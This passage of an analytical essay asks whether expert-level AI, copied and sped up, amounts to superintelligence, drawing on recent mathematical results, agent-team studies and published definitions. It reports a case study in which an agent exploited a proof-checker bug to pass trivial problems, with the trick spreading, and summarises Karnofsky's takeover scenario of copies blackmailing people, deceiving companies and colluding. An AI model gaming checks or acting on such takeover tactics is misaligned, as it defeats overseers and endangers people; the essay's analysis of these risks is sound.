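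The comparison favors the machine, as King and Nori more or less acknowledge. The physicians worked without the colleagues and textbooks they would normally consult on a difficult case. The cases came from the records of Massachusetts General Hospital, and many had needed several specialists. Microsoft graded the answers against the journal's published diagnoses, which groups of doctors had already reached. The result is good evidence that a broad system beats a lone doctor on cases that span specialties, but little evidence about whether it would beat a hospital.

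A single mind with expert skill in every field could combine knowledge across fields without having to bring the right people together. Among 1,000 specialisms there are 499,500 possible pairs, too many for a university to hold a seminar on each to find out which are worth combining. A number theorist who could solve a geometer's problem may never hear of it, because the geometer doesn't know enough number theory to ask her. A system expert in both fields wouldn't have this difficulty, but it would still have to spend time on the problem. A single copy running at human speed can think about only one thing at a time, while a university's thousands of staff work on separate problems simultaneously.

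This advantage depends on how the system holds its knowledge. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends AGI as an "archipelago of experts", a collection of separate modules that each excel in their own domain through specialised rules of thumb, with no powerful analogies linking them. It argues that such a collection could far exceed human performance in countless domains. That may be true, but the collection would have the same problem as a university, in a more extreme form, because no module would have information about what the others were good for. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) also proposes many specialist models in place of one generalist, but organises them into a coordinated "society". Its example is a clinical decision that draws on cardiology, kidney medicine, pharmacology and insurance rules. The coordinator has to recognise which specialists a problem needs,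 which is most of the difficulty when nobody has connected the problem to their field before.

### A proof that joined two fields

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem with tools from a distant part of number theory. This result is probably the best evidence so far on what combining fields can achieve, because nine mathematicians wrote down how they thought the model had done it.

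In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. If the best possible count is written as *n* raised to some power, the conjecture says that the power must approach 1 as *n* grows. The model found arrangements, with arbitrarily many points, in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof with an explicit value for that amount, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Even an amount this small disproves the conjecture, because it does not shrink to zero as *n* grows.

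Erdős's grid already contains some number theory. Each grid point corresponds to a complex number *a* + *bi* with whole-number parts, and a distance recurs often when its square is a sum of two squares in many ways. The model replaced these numbers with the integers of larger and larger number systems. Such integers form a regular lattice in many dimensions, and the model projected a bounded piece of it onto the plane. For a distance to recur often enough, the number systems have to grow without their lattices becoming too sparse. Number theorists had known for decades how to build infinite "towers" of such systems, and had used them to construct error-correcting codes and sphere packings. People do apply this tool across fields, then, though nobody had applied it to this problem.

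Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, believes that if the same experts had been brought together a month earlier and asked for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's counterexample. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. Daniel Litt suspects that specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding some good results. On this account, the model did what a well-chosen committee could have done, which is roughly what one would expect from expert-level breadth.

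Thomas Bloom gives breadth a smaller role in his explanation. He writes that to find the construction, a good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the conjecture, try seriously to disprove it even though Erdős believed it, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish. The first three conditions concern what a person is willing to spend months on, and only the last is clearly about knowledge.

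Jacob Tsimerman's experience supports Bloom's view. Tsimerman knew the number theory and had briefly looked for a counterexample of roughly this kind, using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a great deal of time to think through. Will Sawin adds a technical reason for giving up early. With any one fixed number system, the natural generalisation only reproduces Erdős's old bound, which gives no hint that a sequence of systems would do better. Tsimerman had expertise in both fields and still didn't find the counterexample. The model had knowledge of both fields and much more persistence, and we can't tell from this one case how much each contributed.

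Timothy Gowers offers a way to think about how far this combination could go, which is to measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a hint of *k* bits can still try all 2^*k* possibilities, so the total time is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time needed to work out the proof once the hint is known. Ten missing bits mean about a thousand attempts, which a machine can manage, but forty mean about a trillion. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a short set of hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem, which brought unexpected tools into geometry, would need a considerably longer set. If he is right, a system with expert skill in every field and the capacity to make many attempts can reach results that are a few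 short hints away from existing knowledge. There may be many such results, but nobody knows how many.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later run in which many agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the same problem without internet access. They carried partial results and failed attempts forward over fifteen rounds, and in a 22-page draft they independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's result was a lucky accident. It is weaker evidence about unprompted discovery, because the researchers chose a problem that they knew had just been solved.

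Wood warns that a single published success leaves out all the times an AI claimed a proof and was wrong. In November 2026, Thompson's running list of AI achievements credited 48 agents with finding a Maya site by combining NASA laser scans with archaeological literature. He withdrew the entry when it emerged that archaeologists had mapped the site in a 2025 paper, which the agents had missed.

For a while, AI's mathematical strength seemed limited to combining known ideas. Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that he wanted mathematicians to make more use of AI's breadth. According to Hvylya, he imagined AI making all the easy observations across unexplored fields and leaving the isolated hard problems to people. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued that AI was strong at recombining known ideas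 but weak at building sustained new theory.

That view soon became outdated. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. It is hard to tell whether the proof joins existing fields or invents something new. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, recounts that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages and that he called it a "travesty". Either way, a system that proves what no mathematician could prove in 167 years is beyond expert level in mathematics, so it can't show what breadth alone achieves.

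### A margin in each field or on average

Even if the expert-level system makes discoveries like the unit distance result, whether it counts as superintelligence still depends on how "general ability" is measured, and there is no agreed measure. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, though it is easy to say that humans have more of it than fruit flies.

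One way to compare an expert-level system with a human specialist is to average their scores across fields. If ten fields are each scored out of 100, a leading specialist might score 95 in her own field and 20 in each of the other nine, for an average of 27.5. A system that scores 90 in every field has an average more than three times hers because of its breadth, even though she outscores it in her own field.

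This may be why Remark V seemed natural to Genewein and colleagues. They take their idea of intelligence from the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. They use the score only as an informal guide, and they suggest that the average could be restricted to tasks of present and future human interest. Most computable tasks have nothing to do with any profession, but an expert in every profession would do extremely well on the restricted set.

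Even a restricted average relies on a list of fields that people based on what people do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to treating human ability as general at all. Magnus Carlsen is very good at chess by human standards, but it is not hard to write a program that plays much better, and many animals do things that no human can, such as echolocation. If human experts are narrow specialists, a system that matches all of them has every human specialism, which is remarkable but still some way short of general ability in any absolute sense.

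Most of the stricter definitions, including Good's and Bostrom's, instead compare field by field, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats that as the usual sense of "superintelligence". By that standard, outperforming the specialist in nine fields isn't enough, because the expert-level system doesn't outperform the best people in any of them.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns this kind of requirement into a formula. For each family of tasks, it takes the system's average quality, subtracts that of a team of human experts, and divides by the standard error of the difference:

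*m* = (*q*_AI − *q*_experts) / (*s* / √*N*)

Here *N* is the number of tasks in the family and *s* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. To count as superintelligent, a system must have an *m* above some threshold, such as 2, in every family and must also show sustained self-improvement. The expert-level system has an *m* of about zero against individual professionals and probably a negative *m* against teams, so testing it in more fields only adds more ties and losses.

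The formula makes "margin" mean something weaker than Good had in mind. Because the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, a system that is better by one point on average, with a standard deviation of ten points, reaches an *m* of 2 after 400 tasks. That shows the system is better, but a one-point lead is too small to count as "far surpassing" anybody.

The argument from breadth is much stronger if "expert" means the best in each field, as it does in Keep the Future Human's definition of full AGI. Such a system would at least match every individual in every field, and would beat each of them in nearly all fields. Calling it a superintelligence would stretch the word only a little, though it would still be no better at law than the best lawyer. The test case is a weaker system, only as good as a skilled professional in each field.

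## Whether speed and copying turn expert-level AI into superintelligence

A company that owned an expert-level system would not run just one copy at a human pace. It could copy the system onto every available server, speed it up, run it day and night, and share what any copy learned with all the others. A million copies, each as capable as a competent professional, might together do what no human organisation can. If so, the group could arguably be called superintelligent, even though no single copy would be better at law than a good working lawyer.

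Genewein and colleagues are sympathetic to this argument. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster on better computers, and find it hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to ASI. Their "human level" is that of the median person, so the argument should be stronger for copies of an expert. They also list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. The table applies them to an AI lawyer.

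| Advantage | What it could mean for an AI lawyer |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | It reads a case file as long as several books in seconds. |
| Internal processing speed | It thinks an argument through in minutes, or considers many arguments in parallel. |
| Working memory and memorisation | It keeps every document in a large case in view at once. |
| Substrate independence | It moves to a newer or cheaper computer, perhaps in the middle of a task. |
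| Lossless replication | Its owner copies it along with everything it has learned about the case, and stops or restarts copies as needed. |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Every copy learns from one copy's day in court. |

Most of these advantages give the owner more legal work, or the same work sooner, but better memory can also improve the quality of the work. A lawyer who could keep a hundred thousand pages in mind would notice contradictions that human lawyers miss, and would be better than a professional at that part of the job. So it may be hard to build a system that is exactly as good as a professional and stays at that level.

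Sharing experience between copies is the advantage furthest from current practice. Developers mostly freeze a model's parameters after training, so copies pass on what they learn through notes and messages, much as people do. Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of what one copy did may not be enough to teach another how to make decisions.

Digital minds also have drawbacks. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy. N. Lawrence, as reported by Genewein and colleagues, argues that people build compact models of the world because they can take in and give out information only slowly. A machine without that limit may never need such models, and so may never learn to form them. AI seems to learn some of these models from human writing, but nobody knows whether it learns enough of them.

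### A country of geniuses

The best-known description of a workforce like this is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI" instead.

The definition starts with quality. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, so it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It has all the tools of a remote worker, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and it uses them more skillfully than the most capable humans. It can spend hours, days or weeks on a task by itself, asking for clarification when needed, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

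In the last two clauses of Amodei's definition, the computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the outside world may slow them down. AI systems already worked at about that speed in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Amodei summarizes the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with extra training for some groups.

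Amodei's other name for powerful AI, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", is misleading, because a Nobel laureate is far above a skilled professional and even a single copy would outdo the best humans in most fields. That copy would already be at or near the ASI level on the 2023 DeepMind scale. Glenn Lockwood, on a personal website, therefore fairly describes Amodei's essay as a picture of a world with superintelligence. But the essay can't settle whether copying turns expert-level AI into superintelligence, because copying an AI at the level of a skilled professional would only produce a country of competent professionals.

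Amodei expects limits even for a country of geniuses. Cells take time to grow. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are nearly impossible to predict far ahead. Laws and habits slow progress, and some things are physically impossible. Amodei thinks such AI will eventually get around many of these limits, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on animals.

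He still guesses that biologists could make their most important discoveries at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented, creative researchers. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make these discoveries, and that some come much later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This is a good reason to want more exceptional biologists but a weaker reason to expect much from a million average ones, since the many competent biologists working during those 25 years didn't see it either.

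*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, repeats Amodei's definition of powerful AI in full. It asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate and taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His expected date for powerful AI has moved a little. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one or two years away. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer".

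### Ten million years of work in a year

Suppose a company runs a million copies of the expert-level system, each thinking ten times as fast as a person. In one year they would supply 10 million expert-years of thought. The country in the earlier example had a million practising lawyers, so the copies could do ten years of the whole profession's work every year. This assumes each copy runs only as long as a person works, about 2,000 hours a year. If the copies ran for all 8,760 hours in a year, they would supply nearly 44 million working years.

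Any one project may get little benefit from all this. Take a research project that lasts ten years, of which nine go on thinking and one on waiting for cells to grow. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the nine years to 0.9 but leaves the tenth year alone, so the project takes 1.9 years and finishes about 5.3 times sooner. If *w* is the share of the project that is waiting and *s* is the speed of thought compared with a person's, the project goes faster by a factor of

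1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out what they gain from adding processors.

| Share of the project that is waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, faster thinking can make the project at most ten times faster. Thinking 100 times faster than a human, instead of 10 times, would less than double the project's overall speed. Genewein and colleagues expect the same problem in AI research, where digital researchers would have to run increasingly large experiments and wait for the results.

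Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. With enough laboratories, a million copies could staff a thousand projects with a thousand researchers each, and all of them would finish in 1.9 years. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so running projects in parallel could matter more than finishing any one of them early. The share of time spent waiting isn't completely fixed either, since a well-designed experiment can replace several poor ones. But designing such an experiment takes skill, and the copies are assumed to be no more skilled than professionals.

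### Copies that make the same mistakes

Ten million expert-years from one model are probably worth less than ten million from different people, because the copies have the same gaps in their knowledge. If eleven lawyers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right almost 99% of the time. If the voters are instead copies that all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right 80% of the time, no matter how many copies there are.

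Experiments with small teams show a milder version of this. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams of copies of one model. Performance improved at first as the team grew, because the copies corrected one another, but then fell as they repeated themselves and followed conflicting lines of reasoning. On logic and abstract algebra, adding copies of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, brought no useful gain, and accuracy dropped by 27% between one copy and eight.

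The usual reply is that copies needn't behave identically. Their owner can give them different instructions, documents and roles, and they will have different experiences. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much useful variety this creates. They describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Several agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. According to the study, they could have contained it if they had been able to penalise the cheats.

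### The cost of working together

A team of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form nearly 50 million. Fred Brooks made this point about programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975, and it seems to apply to AI agents too.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Using a team tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared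 with 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked their work.

Later work mostly agrees. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a study that tested seven systems for running agent teams on more than 200 tasks and found that the teams often did little better than a single agent. Agents misunderstood their roles, failed to pass on information or stopped too early. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a team from 10 agents to 20 usually raised the number of tasks it completed, but nearly every model became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%.

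These results count against the idea that a million copies are a million times as good as one, but they don't show that a million copies are no better than ten. Kim and colleagues held the computing budget fixed, so each agent in a larger team could do less computation, whereas the argument for copying depends on each new copy having its own computer. Organisation also helps. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds diminishing returns as teams grow, but its results suggest that structured coordination can limit the overhead. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, organised hundreds of agents into planners, workers and judges, and that they mostly kept a large coding project moving for days.

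The most impressive result from a large team of agents is the Navier–Stokes proof about fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at the same time found it in 88 hours. If they all ran from the start, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by a single agent. They sent 2.7 million messages, around 270 each, or three an hour. Unless most of those messages went to many agents at once, most of the 50 million possible pairs of agents never exchanged a message. The team seems to have kept coordination overhead low partly by limiting communication.

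OpenAI also did much of the coordinating. It told some groups to prove that the fluid always behaves smoothly and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other famous problems and gave them that solution to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

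The run shows that a very large team of agents can do research at the highest level. It is less clear how much the number of agents contributed, because they used a model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI replaced with a further-trained version partway through. Nobody has reported giving the same problem to one agent for a century, or to 100 agents for a year. The Euler solution needed only about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total, which suggests that the quality of the model mattered a lot. Each agent was probably a better mathematician than most professionals, so the team was closer to Amodei's country of geniuses than to a crowd of ordinary experts.

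### Paying for a million copies

Running more copies also takes more computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". Each million dollars adds a little over a dollar per agent-hour, which is very cheap for a mathematician. But a million copies running for a year would use about 10,000 times as many agent-hours as the solution did. If the solution cost $5 million, the copies would cost about $50 billion a year at the same rate.

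The cost may not be an obstacle for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, the $50 billion would fall to about $12 million after six years, a 4,096-fold drop. They also point out that a field can multiply its artificial researchers by twenty within hours or weeks, while training human researchers takes years. But the cost estimate is for work that today's AI can already do. Better models may need much more computing, and their owners may prefer to use it to train the next model.

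### Problems that numbers do not solve

Copying an AI helps least when progress requires an idea that none of the copies can form. Genewein and colleagues call one version of this worry the "abstraction barrier". AI learns mainly from concepts that people have already formed, so it may be very good at recombining them but unable to invent new ones. Suppose engineers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but included only science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. A million copies might not do any better, since they would all lack the same concepts and measurements. People did develop general relativity, but it took centuries of observing the world as well as reading about it.

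Even when copies of an AI can find the answer, adding more copies helps slowly. Timothy Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to find it. As a rough estimate using this measure, if each copy tries a different guess, a million copies can make up for about 20 missing bits of hint in the time one copy takes to try one guess, and a billion can make up for about 30. More precise measurements of a chaotic system also help slowly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gives only ten more days of useful forecast.

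Genewein and colleagues think that a collective of AIs could go far beyond human level even if each member stayed at that level, because companies and research institutes already solve problems that no single employee could. They are less sure how much work can be divided among a group in this way. It may be much of research and development, or only a fairly narrow set of tasks. The case for calling a million expert copies superintelligent is stronger if most valuable work divides well than if the hardest problems need one exceptional mind.

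### Outnumbering people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks human-level AI could be dangerous however these questions are answered. His *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to overpower humanity, as long as there was enough of it.

The argument depends on training a system taking far more computing power than running a copy of it. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 someone builds a system that can do more or less anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year each. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had,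 so their numbers might soon reach billions.

Karnofsky answers several objections. The copies would have no bodies, but they could recruit or blackmail people and operate robots. People could switch off the servers, but the copies might first get property through human allies, or fool a company into thinking they were still working for it. Many companies and governments would have their own AI, but this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs sided with one another. There might be warning signs, as there are before revolutions, but a population can go from peace to fighting suddenly.

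The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that so many copies would coordinate against people at all, which Karnofsky openly takes for granted here to ask what would happen next. The evidence on agent teams makes coordination on that scale look difficult, especially in secret, but not impossible, and a population that large could succeed despite being inefficient. Karnofsky was still making the case in July 2023, when Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* about AIs that are "no smarter than humans".

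Karnofsky uses "superintelligence" for abilities vastly beyond those of humans, so a million expert-level copies of an AI wouldn't qualify in his sense. If he is right, the copies would be just as dangerous without the label, so their danger is not a reason to broaden the term to include them, as people sometimes want to do.

### One system or a crowd

Whether the copies count as "a superintelligence" also depends on whether they form a single system, because the term is singular. Amodei's definition starts by describing "an AI model" and ends by likening the copies to a country, and he doesn't seem to consider the difference important. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies. They mention a theory of group agency under which a company can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of the people in it.

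It is more plausible to count identical copies of an AI as one entity than a company's employees, because the copies start with the same parameters and, if their owner wishes, the same memories. But they diverge soon after they start work. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI collected each group's best ideas and passed them to the others, which made the run more like a research institute with very similar staff than like one mind.

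One way to decide whether many copies of an expert-level AI amount to a superintelligence is to ask the group a question and see whether the answer can draw on what any single copy knows. A person can usually do this with their own memories, but a university usually can't, because the person who answers the phone hasn't met the colleague who knows the answer. If a million copies could do it reliably, it would be natural to call them one system, with a serious claim to being a superintelligence even if no copy was better than a good professional. A million copies that each draft a different client's lease are a very large and cheap law firm, and drafting the leases faster wouldn't make them a superintelligence.

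## Definitions that compare AI with firms, economies or all of humanity

A definition that compares AI with individual people is hard to apply to a million copies of an AI that is as capable as a lawyer. Several recent definitions avoid this difficulty by comparing AI with groups of people, ranging from a single corporation to everyone alive.

### Ten thousand experts with the technology of 2010

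The most detailed of these definitions comes from Genewein and colleagues. They define AGI as a system about as intelligent as one human, at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI on the 2023 DeepMind scale, although that level requires a system to match the median *skilled* adult. They define ASI as a general system with superhuman abilities in virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. To avoid arguing about whether a million copies are one system or many, they require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all of these tasks.

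Committees often do worse than their best member, so Genewein and colleagues count the best result that well-coordinated people, recruited from the whole human population, could achieve. That result could come from one exceptional person or from a team of ideal size. An AI therefore can't meet the definition just by outperforming a badly run committee, or by outperforming a crowd on a problem that one brilliant member would have solved alone.

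They also say that an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. A group of that size is roughly a whole research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also be perhaps ten or more times faster, so it would have about a year for the same problem.

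The definition needs a date because "human performance" rises as people's tools and education improve. Without a date, people could, in the extreme case, match an ASI at any task by first inventing an ASI and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues think that their group could not do this in ten years starting from 2010. The decade after 2010 gives this view some support, since far more than ten thousand people were working on computing and the decade produced GPT-3 and AlphaFold but no superintelligence.

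A single copy of the expert-level system, working at human pace, would need 100,000 years to do the work that ten thousand experts do in ten years. Ten thousand copies that think ten times as fast as people would need one year, and a million such copies would need about four days. The million copies would comfortably beat the human group at a task that divides easily, such as checking every commercial lease in a country. But if a problem needs an exceptional mathematician, the human group can recruit one, and no copy would match her. Together, the copies are an ASI only if such problems are rare enough to fall outside "virtually all tasks", and nobody knows how rare they are.

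The tenfold speed requirement can't apply to every project as a whole, because the steps that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole project can go (Amdahl's law). A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes at least five years, whoever runs it. So the requirement makes more sense for the thinking than for the whole project.

They also consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. This definition doesn't need a date or a headcount. It could also be considerably harder to meet, because people with powerful AI tools might still contribute usefully to systems far beyond today's experts. The expert-level system clearly fails it, whether as one copy or a million, because the best lawyers, surgeons and physicists could improve on its work.

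Genewein and colleagues prefer the bar tied to a date, partly because the other could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could no longer add useful thinking, they would still have to turn the system's abilities into results that people find worthwhile.

### The score behind the definition

Genewein and colleagues can leave "superhuman" fairly loose because they have a formal measure in the background. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both co-authors of the report, published this measure in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent *π* is

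Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(*π*) | The intelligence score of the agent *π* |
| *μ* | An environment, meaning a small world with its own rules and its own rewards for doing well |
| *E* | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward that the agent can expect in *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
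| *K*(*μ*) | The complexity of *μ*, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it |

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates them as it observes more, and plans for the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations, and nobody can work out a real system's exact score either. The report uses the score mainly to show that intelligence can lie on a continuous scale, with AGI somewhere on it, ASI well above AGI, and AIXI at the end. The score can't show where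 ASI begins, so the figures of ten thousand experts and ten years are a separate judgement.

The score would also be a poor test of professional skill. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), and a realistic lawsuit would take far more bits, so learning to win lawsuits would barely change an agent's score. Restricting the score to tasks of human interest would make it a better test, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. The verbal definition of ASI is also stricter than any average, because it requires the system to win almost everywhere.

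### Everyone alive for a year

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a definition with adjustable numbers in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He thought treating AGI as a single threshold made less and less sense, and compared AI with experts who have limited time. A *t*-AGI beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI can answer questions about a short text, a one-day AGI can negotiate a business deal, and a one-month AGI can found a startup or become proficient in a new field. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat experts at basically everything, because longer projects can nearly always be split into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

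The expert-level system is a one-year AGI if its work matches the 90th percentile of practitioners, because it beats nine in ten experts. If its work matches the median practitioner, it beats only half of them, just short of the "most" that the definition requires.

Ngo also defines AGI relative to groups of people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI outperforms any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity working together for a year.

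The change from "most experts" to "any group" matters because a group of one could be the best expert in the world. Under a literal reading, the expert-level system is therefore not even a (1 year, 1)-AGI, although it may be a one-year AGI. It is very far from beating 8 billion people, who include all the best experts and everyone who could help them.

Running more copies only partly helps. Ngo sets aside how many copies run and for how long, because he expects the main obstacle to be whether a system can do a task at all. He confirmed in the discussion below his post that the time limit applies only to the people, so the AI can take any amount of time. Expert copies could spend centuries on a problem and still pass if they eventually found the answer. The DeepMind bar, by contrast, requires the AI to be about ten times faster.

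One commenter doubted that extra time would help much, writing that if GPT-4 can't answer a question about string theory in five minutes, it probably can't answer it in a thousand years. The commenter had once spent a month or two working out how to think about an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and could then use the concepts developed in that time to answer new questions about it almost immediately. Ngo replied that a month of original research is a one-month task, so his framework already covers it. The doubt about extra time seems right for GPT-4, which did not learn as it went along, but is less convincing for newer agents that record their failures and build on partial results.

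Another commenter objected that a year is too short, because becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer. An AI might be able to do every existing profession and still be unable to learn a new one. The 8 billion people already include surgeons and mathematicians, but none of them has experience in a profession that doesn't exist yet, and a one-year contest gives them little time to gain it.

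The comparison also depends on which tools the people may use. Ngo doesn't specify a date, and his 8 billion people include the staff of every AI company. They could spend part of the year building a better AI and let it do the task, which Genewein and colleagues wanted to rule out.

### Corporations and combined experts

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was conceivable that, within ten years, AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The comparison with a corporation is part of this forecast, and the statement separately defines superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", without comparing it to any group of people.

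If the forecast is used as a bar, the expert-level system meets only half of it. A large workforce of copies could produce as much as a big corporation, but no copy exceeds expert skill. The phrase "AI systems" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that one system does a corporation's work or that all the world's AI together does. The second is much easier to achieve.

OpenAI has also used a five-level scale of AI, with "Organizations" as the highest level. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* suggests that AI at this level would match Bostrom's idea of a superintelligence made of many smaller intellects. That seems too generous, because an AI can replace an organisation by doing equally well, whereas Bostrom's collective must vastly outperform existing organisations.

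In Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre treats the ability to run a company as a feature of full AGI. He imagines such a system doing the work of a research hospital, from diagnosis to staff schedules, at least as well as the hospital's top specialists, and for several hospitals at once. He ranks "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks at human expert level but has limited autonomy, below full AGI. The expert-level system falls between the two because it can handle whole jobs by itself but is not as good as the top experts.

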